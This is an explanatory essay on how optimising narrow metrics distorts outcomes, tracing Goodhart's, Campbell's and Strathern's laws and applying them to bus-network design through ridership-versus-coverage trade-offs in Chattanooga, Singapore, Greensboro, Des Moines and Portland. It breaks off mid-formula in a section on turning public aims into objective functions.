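# How optimising a narrow metric reshapes society and crowds out other values

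## Metrics, proxies and what it means to optimise a society

Optimising a system means choosing the possible design that scores best on some quantity. Public bodies do this constantly. An education ministry tries to raise test scores, a central bank tries to keep inflation near a target, and a transport agency tries to carry more passengers for the same money. The quantity is nearly always narrower than the goal it stands for, and economists, psychologists, anthropologists and computer scientists have studied what happens to the parts of the goal it leaves out.

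Societies are optimised piecemeal. One office sets a target for schools, another sets one for hospitals, and the people working under those targets reorganise their work around them. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) calls the extreme case a "proxy-economy", in which a large share of activity and resources goes into the measures without furthering the goals behind them. The paper treats such heavy misallocation as conceivable, but it would take evidence to show that a particular school system or health service has reached that point.

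A town has one primary school and a fixed budget for it. The townspeople want their children to be well educated, by which they mean that the children can read and do sums, know some science, stay curious, keep fit and get on with each other. All of these together, weighted as the people concerned would weight them, make up the *true value*. The school board cannot measure this directly, so it uses the average score on a yearly test of reading and arithmetic. That score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something valued but hard to measure. If the board tells the head teacher to get the score as high as possible, the score becomes the *objective*, the quantity that a decision-maker tries to maximise or minimise. The budget is a *constraint*, a condition that any acceptable plan has to meet. Science, art and physical education, which the townspeople care about but the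 test does not cover, are *omitted values*.

Manheim (2018) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that if reading and arithmetic each make up 50% of the measured outcome, then science, art and physical education all count for 0%. This is true even if nobody on the board dislikes art.

An objective, unlike a constraint, has no stopping point. If the board had told the head that every child must leave able to read a newspaper, and left the rest to her judgement, reading would have been a constraint. Once she had met it, she could have spent the remaining hours on other things. When the objective is a higher test score, another hour of test practice is worthwhile as long as it raises the score at all.

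Boards use proxies for practical reasons. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that a measure has to be ready in time for the decision it serves, so it cannot include long-run outcomes. A board setting next year's budget, for example, cannot wait to see how pupils turn out at forty. The paper also notes that resources for collecting the measure are limited, so a standardised test can hold only so many items. *The sterile society* adds that, for organisms as well as institutions, directly pursuing a complicated goal with many parts often takes too much computation and energy, and using a simple indicator that correlates with it takes less.

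*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) formalises this by giving every option ω (here, every possible way of running the school) a true score G(ω) and a measured score M(ω). The discrepancy between them is ξ(ω) = M(ω) − G(ω). The decision-maker wants the option with the highest G but picks the one with the highest M. If ξ is about the same for every option, choosing by M does no harm. If ξ varies a lot, the chosen option will tend to have a large ξ, because a large ξ raises M.

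The notation assumes a single true score, which is doubtful for schooling. Manheim lists life satisfaction, fitness for the job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizenship among the things people want from education, and notes that these goals often conflict. When they conflict, no proxy can track them all, and people who argue about the metric may actually disagree about what education is for.

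### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement about proxies, began as an aside about money. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, and Andrew Crockett examined whether the quantity of money was a leading indicator of output and prices. They at first found quite a stable relationship, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), but it did not last. According to *Lifetime achievement*, Central Banking's profile of Goodhart, the monetary shocks of 1972 and 1973 undid the attempt to show that the demand for money was predictable and left him sceptical of simple approaches. The UK authorities had adopted a new system of monetary management in 1971, and in *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) described the experience of operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

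*Goodhart's law*, Goodhart's own account posted on a central-banking blog in 2018, shows that his original point was much narrower than the slogan. In the early 1970s central banks were adopting monetary targets, hoping to control inflation by managing the quantity of money. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money stock that had so far had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some weakening was to be expected after the oil shock and the property boom and bust, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. So at a conference in Sydney, Goodhart proposed as a "law" that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, the conference took place in July 1975 and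 his paper was the first to refer to the law. Goodhart says he meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

In this version, the relationship between two quantities breaks down, even if the money is counted correctly. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates the point with wedding rings. Ring sales in April may well predict weddings in June and, let us suppose, births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children without marrying. The count of rings sold would still be accurate, but it would no longer predict births.

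The economist Robert Lucas made much the same point in a more developed form. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, is that relationships estimated under one policy cannot be used to predict the results of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Steele considers Goodhart's version more pessimistic, because Lucas's allows forecasters to account for people's reactions by building them into the model. Goodhart considers his own version more general, because the authorities react too. He observes that once they have set a target, they want to show that they have met it, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others to do so.

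Donald Campbell, a Northwestern University psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, warned in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that social indicators tend to become the goal of social action in place of the problems "they but imperfectly indicate". He also warned that once officials use records as public indicators, politically motivated changes in record keeping will follow. His example was Chicago, where recorded petty larceny rose sharply after Orlando Wilson reorganised the police. Wilson had also changed how the police kept records, and many complaints had previously gone unrecorded. Recorded homicides hardly changed, which fits Campbell's remark that some measures are more susceptible than others to changes in record keeping.

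Campbell's law comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which Campbell had presented at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. It holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's examples, some American jurisdictions judged their police by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could inflate the rate by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving them. They could also raise it through plea bargaining, which distorted the justice process itself. A burglar caught in the act might get a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that in many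 cases the man had not committed them. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

The best-known wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was condensing a formula that Keith Hoskin had published the year before, but the shift from "regularity" to something like "measure" predates both. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) already credits Goodhart with teaching that a statistic which gives true readings when used for observation gives false ones when used for control. Strathern's own example was the degree examination. The more everyone expects an upper second, the less it distinguishes one student from another, even if no one cheats.

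Goodhart's remark concerns a relationship between two variables, one of which the authorities want to use to control the other. Campbell's law concerns a social indicator and, in its second half, the part of social life that the indicator describes. Strathern's sentence covers any measure, but makes a claim only about the measure itself. Campbell has the better claim to priority, since the idea appears in the 1969 article and he gave his talk in Hungary fourteen months before the Sydney conference. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who split the phenomenon into four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". Goodhart's name stuck, though, usually attached to Strathern's wording, so Goodhart's law now generally means that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target.

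### Corruption, crowding out and selection

People now invoke Goodhart's law for situations that differ a good deal, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A measure becomes corrupted when it stops tracking what it is meant to measure. In a teaching experiment in Texarkana that Campbell describes, contractors paid according to pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test, so the scores no longer showed what the pupils had learned. Corruption can also happen without any dishonesty. When Germany changed its divorce law in 1900, the divorce rate shifted, but Campbell thought marital harmony had probably not improved, so the rate had become a worse guide to discord.

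Sometimes a measure stays accurate but the values it omits still suffer. Pupils really do read and calculate better, and the test records this correctly, but the extra hours were taken from science and art. An audit for cheating would find nothing wrong. *Crowding out* is the loss an omitted value suffers because resources, effort or attention move to what the proxy counts. Strathern's sentence does not cover this case, since the measure is still a good one, though the second half of Campbell's law comes closer.

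Sometimes several outcomes are acceptable, and the choice of measure determines which one comes about. For example, a school that can afford one more teacher will assign her to the children just short of the pass mark if the board counts passes, and to the strongest pupils if it counts top marks. Reasonable people could defend either choice. The measure changes which children get help, even though no one has gamed it and perhaps nothing has got worse.

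Corruption, crowding out and selection each need a different test. To detect corruption, an investigator needs a second, independent measure of the same thing, such as another reading test that no one has prepared for. Crowding out shows up only in records of what the proxy leaves out, and often no such records exist. Selection leaves no trace in the school's own figures, so the investigator has to compare the school with the one the board would have got by counting something else.

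### When a trade-off becomes a complaint

Every budget requires trade-offs. An hour of reading is an hour without art, whatever a school board measures. Even a board that weighed everything its town cares about would give some subjects less time than their defenders want. So if art loses hours after a reading target is introduced, that alone is not an argument against the target. Perhaps the children could not read and needed those hours more for reading than for art.

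To call a loss crowding out, a critic must first show that the target caused it. Campbell's 1969 article is largely about how difficult it is to establish such claims. After a record number of road deaths in 1955, Connecticut cracked down on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell objected that 1956 might have been a drier year, that deaths varied from year to year anyway, and that a better year usually follows an exceptionally bad one whatever anybody does. He accepted that the crackdown had had some effect only after comparing Connecticut with four similar states. The same doubts apply to losses. If art teaching shrank after a test was introduced, it may have been shrinking already, or the town may have cut the school's funding in the same year.

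The critic also has to show that the exchange was bad, meaning that another plan within the same budget would have served the people concerned better, even after counting the gains in reading. This is harder because it requires weighing things that nobody has measured, and the board wanted a proxy because of that difficulty.

Suppose the school moves hours from art to arithmetic one at a time. The first few may do the children a lot of good. Later ones do less good and displace the last remaining art lessons. If true value peaks and then declines while the score keeps rising, this is called *proxy failure*. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a simple measure of this failure for software agents that learn from rewards. Let f(λ) be the true reward that an agent obtains when trained on the proxy with optimisation pressure λ, running from 0 to 1, and let λ* be the pressure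 at which f is highest. The measure is the difference f(1) − f(λ*), which is zero if true reward is still at its highest under full pressure and negative if it has fallen.

By that standard, a school can lose all its art without failing, as long as each hour moved still leaves the children better off on balance. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) similarly classifies cases by what happens to the goal as the proxy rises. In the "no Goodhart" case, the two stay correlated and the goal approaches its maximum; in the weak case, they stop being correlated and raising the proxy further brings no progress; in the strong case, the goal falls towards its minimum. These categories don't settle whether a complaint about crowding out was fair, because a school may have improved overall and still have done worse than it would have by keeping two hours of art a week. Its result should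 be compared with the best plan the budget allowed, which may not be any of the timetables the school went through as it moved hours.

People can also object to how a choice was made. If a school board cuts art after comparing it with reading, parents can dispute the decision, but if the board looked only at test scores, it made the cut without considering that comparison. The cut might still be right, but no one has had to defend it. When all the outcomes were acceptable, this is the only objection left. For example, the same bus budget can pay for a few frequent lines that carry many passengers or a thin network of routes that puts nearly everyone near a stop, and neither network is a failure. Residents can still object if officials picked the network by deciding which figure to maximise and never told them that there was a choice.

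## How one bus budget yields different networks under different targets

A transit agency with a *ridership goal* designs its network to carry as many passengers as the budget allows. An agency with a *coverage goal* tries to give as many people as possible some service nearby. Jarrett Walker, an American consultant who designs bus networks, introduced this distinction in an academic paper. In *Basics*, a post on his blog Human Transit, he explains it with a fictional town that can afford to run 18 buses. Homes and workplaces are spread across the town, but most of them lie along a few main roads.

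If ridership is the only goal, the planner puts all 18 buses on the busiest roads. Buses come often and many people ride, but people on the edge of town have a long walk or no service. If coverage is the only goal, the planner runs a route down every street. Everyone lives near a stop, but buses come so rarely that few people can bear the wait. The Des Moines Area Regional Transit Authority (DART) used the same town to explain the choice to its residents. DART's *Choices* puts the interval between buses at perhaps 15 minutes in the first network and perhaps 60 in the second, although both networks cost the same to run.

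### Why density and frequency matter so much

Walker attributes the split to the "non-linear payoff" of density and frequency. A bus on a main road passes more homes and workplaces per kilometre than a bus on the outskirts, so it can pick up more people per hour of driver time. Main roads also tend to be straight and easy to reach on foot, which makes the ride faster and encourages more people nearby to use the stop.

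Frequency is harder to explain to people who drive. In Strong Towns' podcast interview *The Transit Tradeoff No City Can Escape*, Walker asks them to imagine a gate across their driveway that opens once an hour. Passengers also have to wait again whenever they change buses. If two lines each run every 10 minutes, the change adds about five minutes on average. If they run hourly without coordinated timetables, it adds about thirty, and many trips across town are no longer worth making. Infrequent lines therefore work poorly together, and adding more of them does little to help.

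Jarrett Walker + Associates' *Choices & Concepts Report* (2023) for Greensboro, North Carolina, describes a network in which most routes run every 30 or 60 minutes. Because service is so infrequent, the agency times the routes to meet downtown, where passengers can change buses without a long wait. Crosstown routes would spare people the detour through the centre, but unless they ran often, the extra waiting would cancel out the time saved.

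An extra bus usually adds the most riders where there are already many people and fairly good service. But once a bus comes every five minutes, another one hardly shortens the wait, so a planner with a large enough budget would start opening new routes even if ridership were the only goal. Few American agencies are close to that point.

The two goals also reflect different things people want from transit. High ridership takes cars off the road, lowers the subsidy per passenger and lets a city grow denser without severe congestion. Wide coverage lets people who cannot drive reach a doctor or a shop, and it gives every district that pays for the buses some service in return. Walker considers both sets of aims legitimate and says the choice between them has no technical answer.

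### An invented example

Suppose the town has 18 buses and a round trip on any route takes 90 minutes. If *n* buses are evenly spaced on a route, one passes each stop every 90/*n* minutes. The town can run two routes with nine buses each, so that a bus comes every 10 minutes, or nine routes with two buses each, so that one comes every 45 minutes.

Suppose that 7,000 of the town's 10,000 residents live by the two main streets. If 20% of those 7,000 ride the frequent service, it carries 1,400 people and leaves the other 3,000 residents without a bus. If 5% of all residents ride the infrequent service, it carries 500 people and leaves nobody without a bus. An agency that wants the most passengers will choose the frequent service, while one that wants the fewest residents without a bus will choose the infrequent one.

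The percentages are guesses, but the ranking does not depend on their being exact. The thin network would have to attract 14% of all residents to match the frequent network's 1,400 riders. Alternatively, the share of people beside the frequent service who use it would have to fall to about 7% for the two networks to have equal ridership.

Coverage is also a narrow measure. Suppose the planner runs one bus on each of the seven outlying routes, giving a 90-minute service, and shares the other 11 buses between the main streets, where they come every 15 to 18 minutes. Everyone still lives near a stop. If the agency counts only that, the plan ties with the nine equal routes, even though people on the outskirts now have half the service. Under the *max-min rule*, the planner picks the design that makes the worst-served person or trip as well served as possible. The planner would therefore choose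 the nine equal routes, which give the worst-served residents a bus every 45 minutes instead of every 90, however many passengers the main streets lose.

### Two objectives in Chattanooga

In *Designing Equitable Transit Networks* (2023), Pavia, Martínez Mori and colleagues computed the best networks under different objectives for a real place, Chattanooga and the surrounding Hamilton County in Tennessee, which has about 366,000 people. Invented ridership rates could have produced any gap between the networks. The researchers reduced each census tract to its central point, joined the points with straight lines, and used census data to count the commuters from each tract to every other, which gave 46,008 origin-destination pairs.

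A solver then chose which links to install within a budget, ignoring the existing bus routes. Each point had to have as many links leading in as leading out, so that vehicles could circulate.

Pavia and colleagues scored each pair by comparing the trip on the new network with the shortest possible path, which they assumed a driver would take. They supposed that passengers tolerate detours up to twice the shortest path. If ℓ* is the shortest distance and ℓ the distance on the network, the utility of the trip is

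u = 2 − ℓ/ℓ* when ℓ is less than 2ℓ*, and 0 otherwise.

A direct trip scores 1, a trip 1.5 times as long scores 0.5, and a trip that is twice as long or impossible scores 0.

The set of networks the solver could choose from stayed the same throughout, and only the objective changed. When every pair has equal priority, the two main objectives are:

- **Total utility:** maximise Σ b·u, summed over all pairs, where b is the number of people who want to make the trip.
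- **Max-min rule:** maximise the smallest u among all pairs.

The number of travellers, b, appears only in the first formula. Under total utility, a pair with 500 commuters counts 500 times as much as a pair with one. Under the max-min rule, the pair with one commuter can determine the shape of the whole network if it is the hardest to serve.

Maximising total utility left a small subset of pairs with no usable service, because spending the money elsewhere shortened more people's journeys and raised the total. The max-min rule served every pair when the budget was big enough. With a smaller budget, the worst pair scores zero whatever the planner builds, so the rule gives the same score to a network that serves most of the county and one that serves nobody.

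Pavia and colleagues also sorted the pairs into five priority groups, using car ownership and household income in the tract where the commuters live. Without any weighting for need, the max-min rule gave every group a lower average utility than maximising ridership did, including the group that most needed transit. The rule protects the worst-off pair, which is a journey that is hard to serve but not necessarily one that poor people make. Keeping that journey tolerable uses money that could have made other journeys more direct in every group.

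When the researchers weighted the pairs by need, the neediest areas could do better than under the ridership objective, usually at the expense of other groups. Weighting within the total-utility objective lowered average utility for most groups at very low budgets, but helped the high-priority groups at moderate ones. At high budgets, weighting made no difference under either objective because the network could serve everyone well, and with enough money to connect every pair by its shortest path, all the objectives serve everyone equally well. Pavia and colleagues suspect that most cities have moderate budgets, where the choice of objective matters.

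The findings about weighting are less secure than the unweighted results. The paper gives the poorest tracts the lowest scores, but its formulas favour pairs with high scores, so it is unclear exactly how the weighting worked.

The max-min rule gives no weight to other pairs once the worst-served pair is as well off as it can be. To address this weakness, Pavia and colleagues also tested a method that first raised the utility of the worst-served pair, then that of the second worst while holding the first at its new level, and so on. At 80% of the largest budget, this sometimes reduced the average utility of all pairs.

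The model leaves out frequency, transfers and vehicle capacity, and the number of travellers stays fixed regardless of the network's quality. The paper's "maximum ridership" therefore measures how well the network fits existing commutes. Because the model doesn't include waiting, it omits half of Walker's explanation. The different objectives still produce different networks, but only because a limited set of links cannot give everyone a direct path.

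### Singapore's metro and two hypothetical ones

Real cities do not design their networks from scratch. *System optimality versus self-organization in metro networks* (Dong, Zhou and Schläpfer, 2026) measures how much Singapore's metro differs from two computer-generated networks built from the same travel data. The data came from the phones of about 245,000 active users in September 2019 and covered about 2.8 million trips by all means of travel.

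For the first network, which they call self-organised, they drew a straight line for each trip and broke it into points. They then repeatedly moved each point a little towards places where many lines ran close together, until the lines merged into stable corridors. The result resembles the paths that walkers wear across a lawn. For the second, system-optimal network, they laid a grid of 500-metre squares over the island and chose a travel speed for each link to minimise the total travel time of all trips. They capped the sum of the speeds to stand in for a construction budget.

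The real metro was closer to the self-organised network than to the system-optimal one. The mean Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two shapes lie, was 5.49 km to the self-organised network and 6.97 km to the system-optimal one. Dong and colleagues also spread weight over each network's stations according to their importance, and calculated how far that weight would have to move to turn the real metro into each alternative. The distance was 1.39 km for the self-organised network and 2.12 km for the system-optimal one.

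All three networks have broadly similar outlines. They differ most around the nature reserve in the middle of the island, which the system-optimal network crosses and the other two go around. When Dong and colleagues barred the optimiser from building in the reserve, the real metro was still closer to the self-organised network than to the system-optimal one. But Singapore is now building a line that tunnels under the reserve, along a corridor that only the system-optimal network had included.

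Dong and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive, so it does not show that Singapore's planners followed existing travel habits. Both hypothetical networks start from trips that the real metro has already influenced. The researchers argue that this affects both networks equally, which seems doubtful. The self-organised network forms corridors where trips already concentrate, and people who have settled or found work near stations will travel along the metro's lines. The optimiser can put a link anywhere that saves time, so it is less likely to reproduce the metro's existing lines.

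On the choice of targets, the study shows only that a network designed to minimise Singapore's total travel time, a standard objective in transport engineering, would differ from the one the city has. Neither hypothetical network was designed for fairness, so the distances do not show what a coverage goal would have produced.

### When one plan is best on both counts

A real network can also be far from the best possible one under every target. If so, the agency can improve on several targets at once, and poor design may explain part of the apparent conflict between goals.

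Bullinger, Elkind and Köck (2026), in *Fair and Efficient Investment in Public Transportation*, give an example in which two travellers have journeys of 10 and 13 minutes and the planner can cut the travel time on one link to zero. Improving a 10-minute link that neither traveller currently uses brings their journeys down to 4 and 5 minutes. A more obvious choice is the longest link on one of their current routes, which takes 6 minutes. Improving that one brings both journeys down to 7 minutes, since the first traveller can switch to it as well. A planner who cared only about total travel time and one who cared only about the worse-off traveller would both choose the unused link, because it gives a total of 9 minutes instead of 14 and a longest journey of 5 minutes instead of 7.

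A planner who improves one link at a time, always picking the one that helps most at that moment, can easily miss plans like this. Suppose each traveller has a direct route slightly shorter than a motorway they could all share. The planner will spend the money on pieces of the separate routes because no single piece of the motorway looks worth upgrading, even though upgrading all of it would help everyone far more. Bullinger and colleagues prove that this method offers no better worst-case guarantee than leaving the network alone, both for total travel time and for the worst-off traveller's time.

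They also show that the best plan can be hard to compute. A fast algorithm finds it for one traveller, but for an unlimited number the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the network grows. If improving a link halves its travel time, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a longest journey less than 1.5 times the best achievable, unless P equals NP.

This theory describes a simplified network in which every improvement costs the same, and it does not measure how often fairness and efficiency coincide in real cities. But it gives a reason to expect that an agency that has adjusted its routes one at a time for decades could make its network both fairer and more efficient.

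### Greensboro, Des Moines and Portland

Walker's firm has helped to redesign the bus networks of Greensboro, Des Moines and Portland, Oregon. For Greensboro and Des Moines, it drew up one network favouring ridership and one favouring coverage, and published figures for both. Its main measure is the number of jobs a resident can reach in 45 minutes, including walking, waiting, riding and changing buses. Walker explains in Human Transit's *Just "Prioritize Ridership"* that ridership is not very predictable, because pandemics and economic conditions affect it. The figures therefore show how useful each network would be and are not forecasts of passenger numbers.

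Greensboro has about 300,000 people and wants to become a city where owning a car is optional. Its two concepts assumed an extra $27 million a year in funding. According to Human Transit's *Greensboro*, both would run more than twice the service the city had at the time. Des Moines had no extra funding, and its two concepts used the same amount of service as the existing network. The table combines results from the City of Greensboro's *GoBORO Route Performance* and DART's *Concepts*.

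| City and measure | Existing network | Ridership concept | Coverage concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greensboro: residents near any service | 52% | 55% | 76% |
| Greensboro: residents near a bus every 15 minutes | none | 34% | 15% |
| Greensboro: jobs a typical resident can reach | baseline | +140% | +86% |
| Greensboro: jobs a typical resident in poverty can reach | baseline | +122% | +51% |
| Des Moines: residents near any service | 44% | 38% | 67% |
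| Des Moines: jobs near any service | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Des Moines: jobs an average resident can reach | baseline | +23% | −9% |

In Greensboro, a typical resident could reach about 29% more jobs under the ridership concept than under the coverage concept (2.40 divided by 1.86). In Des Moines, the difference is about 35%. But under the ridership concept, the share of residents near any service is 21 percentage points lower in Greensboro and 29 points lower in Des Moines.

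With extra money, both of Greensboro's concepts beat the existing network on every measure in the table, so the city was choosing between two kinds of improvement. In Des Moines, by contrast, the ridership concept would have left some current passengers without a bus, and the coverage concept would have made the average resident's travel worse. This difference fits the Chattanooga result that objectives conflict less as budgets grow, although the gap between Greensboro's two concepts was still wide even with service doubled.

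The coverage figures need some care because they count everyone in an on-demand zone as near service, much like the residents with a bus every 90 minutes in the invented town. A large part of the increase in Greensboro comes from these zones, where passengers book a ride instead of waiting at a stop. DART's coverage concept has similar zones, where a ride could take up to an hour to arrive and the passenger may have to walk to a major street.

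In Des Moines, the ridership figures probably understate how far the two goals diverge. DART is an organisation of cities, any of which can leave. Human Transit's *Des Moines* explains that the designers therefore gave each city the highest-ridership service they could find for it. A pure ridership network would have moved almost all the buses into the city of Des Moines.

DART then surveyed the public, and respondents preferred the ridership concept on average, according to DART's *Engagement*. The agency's governing commission told staff to lean towards ridership but to favour coverage in the suburbs of Altoona, Ankeny and Clive. DART's *Draft Network* reports that the commission also limited the budget, which meant cutting hours of service by about 10%. Even before this cut, DART's service had grown by 1% since 2009 while the population of Greater Des Moines grew by 24%, according to METRO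 Magazine.

The new routes began running in June 2026. Despite the cut, the average resident can reach 15% more jobs within 45 minutes, according to DART's *Final Network*, and Walker reports that the number of residents with some service rose by 5%. Both measures improved because the old network had wasted buses. It had catered to suburban commuters who parked and rode into town, many of whom now work from home, and its routes did not connect at set times downtown. This looks like a real example of what Bullinger and colleagues describe, a plan that beats the existing one on both measures.

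After the planners had removed the waste, they still had to choose between ridership and coverage. The final network gives less access to jobs than the ridership concept and reaches far fewer people than the coverage concept, though both concepts had 10% more service.

Greensboro also settled on a mixture. Passenger Transport's *Considering a Car-Optional Greensboro* describes a draft that put 70% of resources into frequency and 30% into coverage. The Carolinian's *Sustainability Efforts Continue as Greensboro Plans to Become Car-Optional* (2025) reports that the finished plan would let a typical resident reach 154% more jobs. The figure for the earlier ridership concept was 140%, which suggests that the concept was not the best available, unless the two estimates rest on different assumptions. In March 2025 the plan still needed city council approval, and its main funding source was a proposed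 half-cent sales tax.

Portland's transit agency, TriMet, named ridership and equity as its two goals. It defined equity as shifting service towards people with lower incomes and historically excluded racial groups. It had money for about 10% more service than in 2019. Human Transit's *Portland* explains that the agency could have kept every existing route and spent only the new money on poorer areas. Instead it presented a single concept that also cut some services to move further towards equity, and asked residents whether this went too far or not far enough.

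TriMet cut routes that served neither goal, mostly in affluent, low-density areas such as the city's southwest hills. It also removed rush-hour express buses that duplicated all-day lines to a hilltop hospital district, because the express buses were no longer full and did little for staff working other shifts. The loudest objections concerned a bus to Lewis & Clark College, a small liberal arts college where ridership was poor.

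Planetizen's *TriMet Ridership Grows Thanks to Realignment, Schedule Changes* (2024) reports that TriMet had changed 26 of its 76 bus lines since early 2023, and that ridership on those lines rose by more than 17%. The figure excludes six lines where the plan reduced service and where ridership losses would be expected. Ridership was also still recovering from the pandemic. TriMet published one concept instead of two, so there are no figures for how a network designed only for ridership would have differed.

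### Yglesias, Walker and the size of the gap

The columnist Matthew Yglesias argues in *American transit agencies should prioritize ridership over other goals* that ridership is a decent proxy for nearly everything else people want from transit. He concedes that one route might maximise ridership while a slightly different one would do more for equity, the environment or economic development, but he thinks these differences are "either pretty rare or pretty small" in practice.

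He limits the claim to the present-day United States, where most people have cars and those who have neither a car nor good transit are a very marginalised group. An agency looking for passengers there will tend to find concentrations of poor people. In India, which has 59 cars per 1,000 people, a new metro line could attract huge numbers of passengers without reaching the poorest. He also argues that any substantial rise in ridership in cities like Chicago or Boston would clearly lower emissions, and asks how a slow, infrequent train between Cleveland and Columbus could help the economy if nobody rides it.

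Yglesias acknowledges that ridership conflicts with coverage, citing Walker's work on the conflict and giving his own bus stop as an example. The stop is a block and a half from his home, and without it he would walk three and a half blocks. But if the agency removed half the stops on the route, buses would move faster and the same number of drivers could run them more often. He would rather keep his stop, and he accepts that ridership would be higher if everyone in his position lost theirs.

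Walker replied in January 2023 that the divergences between ridership and equity "aren't always small". Many poor Americans have moved to suburbs with fast roads, missing pavements and disconnected streets, where buses must make long loops and few people can easily walk to a stop. An agency that cared only about ridership would skip many of these places and concentrate on dense inner districts, some of which are becoming richer. In Portland, he says, pursuing both goals produced a network with low-ridership service only in low-income and minority areas. He grants that ridership and equity "overlap more than they differ", and that Yglesias is right over the long term, when frequent service and dense development can reinforce each other.

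Yglesias and Walker are partly talking about different decisions. Jacob Manaker, a reader commenting on Walker's reply, pointed out that Yglesias's examples are mostly about building railways, while Walker's are about where to run existing buses. In construction, the divergence between targets often does look small. Yglesias describes how New York mined two stations of its Second Avenue subway, which cost more than digging up the street but spared the neighbours some disruption. Mining did nothing for ridership, and it is hard to see how it helped equity. A bus, however, can't serve a poor suburb and a busy main street at the same time.

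They also disagree about what a passenger count leaves out. Another reader argued that an unridden bus helps nobody, so any service that promotes equity will show up in ridership. Walker answered that access has value whether or not people use it. A third reader, commenting on the Portland plan, added that even among passengers, ridership can be a poor measure of need. Someone who will take the bus only if it comes every 10 minutes instead of every 15 probably has a car, while someone who takes an hourly bus probably does not. That sounds right, but it doesn't justify running buses hourly. A fourth reader replied that an hourly bus is of little use to a shop assistant who loses her job if she is late.

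The share of residents who live near any service differs between the two concepts by 21 percentage points in Greensboro and by 29 points in Des Moines, where the designers had deliberately softened the ridership concept. These gaps are large, but Yglesias accepts this trade-off, so they weaken his argument only if coverage is part of what people mean by equity. It often is, since people who say that a bus system should leave nobody behind are asking for coverage.

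If equity means the average access of poor people, the evidence from Greensboro supports Yglesias. A typical resident in poverty could reach 122% more jobs under the ridership concept and 51% more under the coverage concept. Poor residents could therefore reach about 47% more jobs under the ridership concept than under the coverage concept, compared with about 29% more for residents in general. In Chattanooga, too, spreading service to every pair of places lowered average access for the neediest group. Both results count against the assumption that a thin network helps the poor most.

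Maximising ridership may not be the best an agency can do for poor people. Greensboro's figure describes a typical resident in poverty, who can gain a great deal while others in poverty have no bus at all. Greensboro also compared ridership only with general coverage, not with a network aimed at low-income areas. TriMet designed such a network, and in Chattanooga the neediest group could do better under a design weighted towards it than under the ridership objective, if the paper's weighting worked as intended. Yglesias seems right that maximising ridership serves poor people better than spreading buses evenly, but Walker also seems right that an agency can do better still by aiming service at them directly.

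It is harder to judge how rare such divergences are. Walker, who designs networks for a living, says it is "extremely common" in the United States to find small pockets of low-income riders scattered across suburbs. But one of his readers objected that he may see a biased selection of cases, because agencies are more likely to hire him when they face a difficult trade-off. The missing evidence is a comparison, across many cities and at the same budget, between a network designed only for ridership and one designed for ridership and equity together. Walker replied that his firm had unpublished work on this trade-off for a major US agency and hoped to release it soon.

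## How a public aim is turned into a formula

Walker and Yglesias disagree about how well ridership stands in for the other things people want from buses, but a passenger is easy to define. When a council tells its officials to "serve the public well", they have nothing to compute until somebody settles which decisions are open, what to count, which quantity to maximise, what conditions every plan must meet, and how to add one person's gain to another's. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) go through this process and argue that every stage involves judgements about what matters, although the finished formula can look objective.

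### What can be decided and what is counted

The planner in the invented town could choose the routes but not the number of buses. With the fleet fixed at 18, service in the outskirts can improve only if service on the main streets gets worse. A council that could raise a small local tax might improve service in both districts by paying for more buses. Whoever fixed the fleet ruled out that option, and the planner's calculation doesn't show that this choice was made.

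Laufer and colleagues give the example of a regulator's fine, which in reality results from deliberation and bureaucratic procedure, but which a model may reduce to one number that the regulator sets at will. Modellers also separate decisions that affect each other. For example, a transport authority might first choose how many lanes to reserve for shared cars and then set the toll. But the toll affects how many people drive, and so how much the reserved lanes help, while the lane rules affect how much money the toll raises. An authority that makes the two choices separately can easily end up with a poor combination.

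Then the modeller has to choose what to measure. A transit model may represent a bus by its capacity, route and fuel level, and leave out whether the driver waits for someone running to the stop.

Even a carefully kept count can mostly reflect something other than the aim it is meant to track. *There's No Such Thing as Society in the Objective Function* (Leek, 2026) describes how the British government celebrated a 35% fall in sewage spills in 2025. The figure was the number of spills per storm overflow, an outlet that releases sewage when heavy rain fills the sewers. Leek objects that it doesn't measure whether rivers are clean and that it changes with rainfall. A dry year could improve it even if no water company had repaired a pipe.

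As with the school's test score, picking the highest measured value tends to favour options that the measure overrates. Laufer and colleagues cite Harry Markowitz's method for choosing the best mix of investments. Practitioners found that it did worse than human judgement, and worse even than splitting the money equally. Later work showed that it favoured the assets with the largest estimation errors.

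### Adding up people's gains

Suppose one bus plan saves 100 commuters 10 minutes each, and another saves 20 hospital patients 40 minutes each. A common way to compare them is a weighted sum,

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

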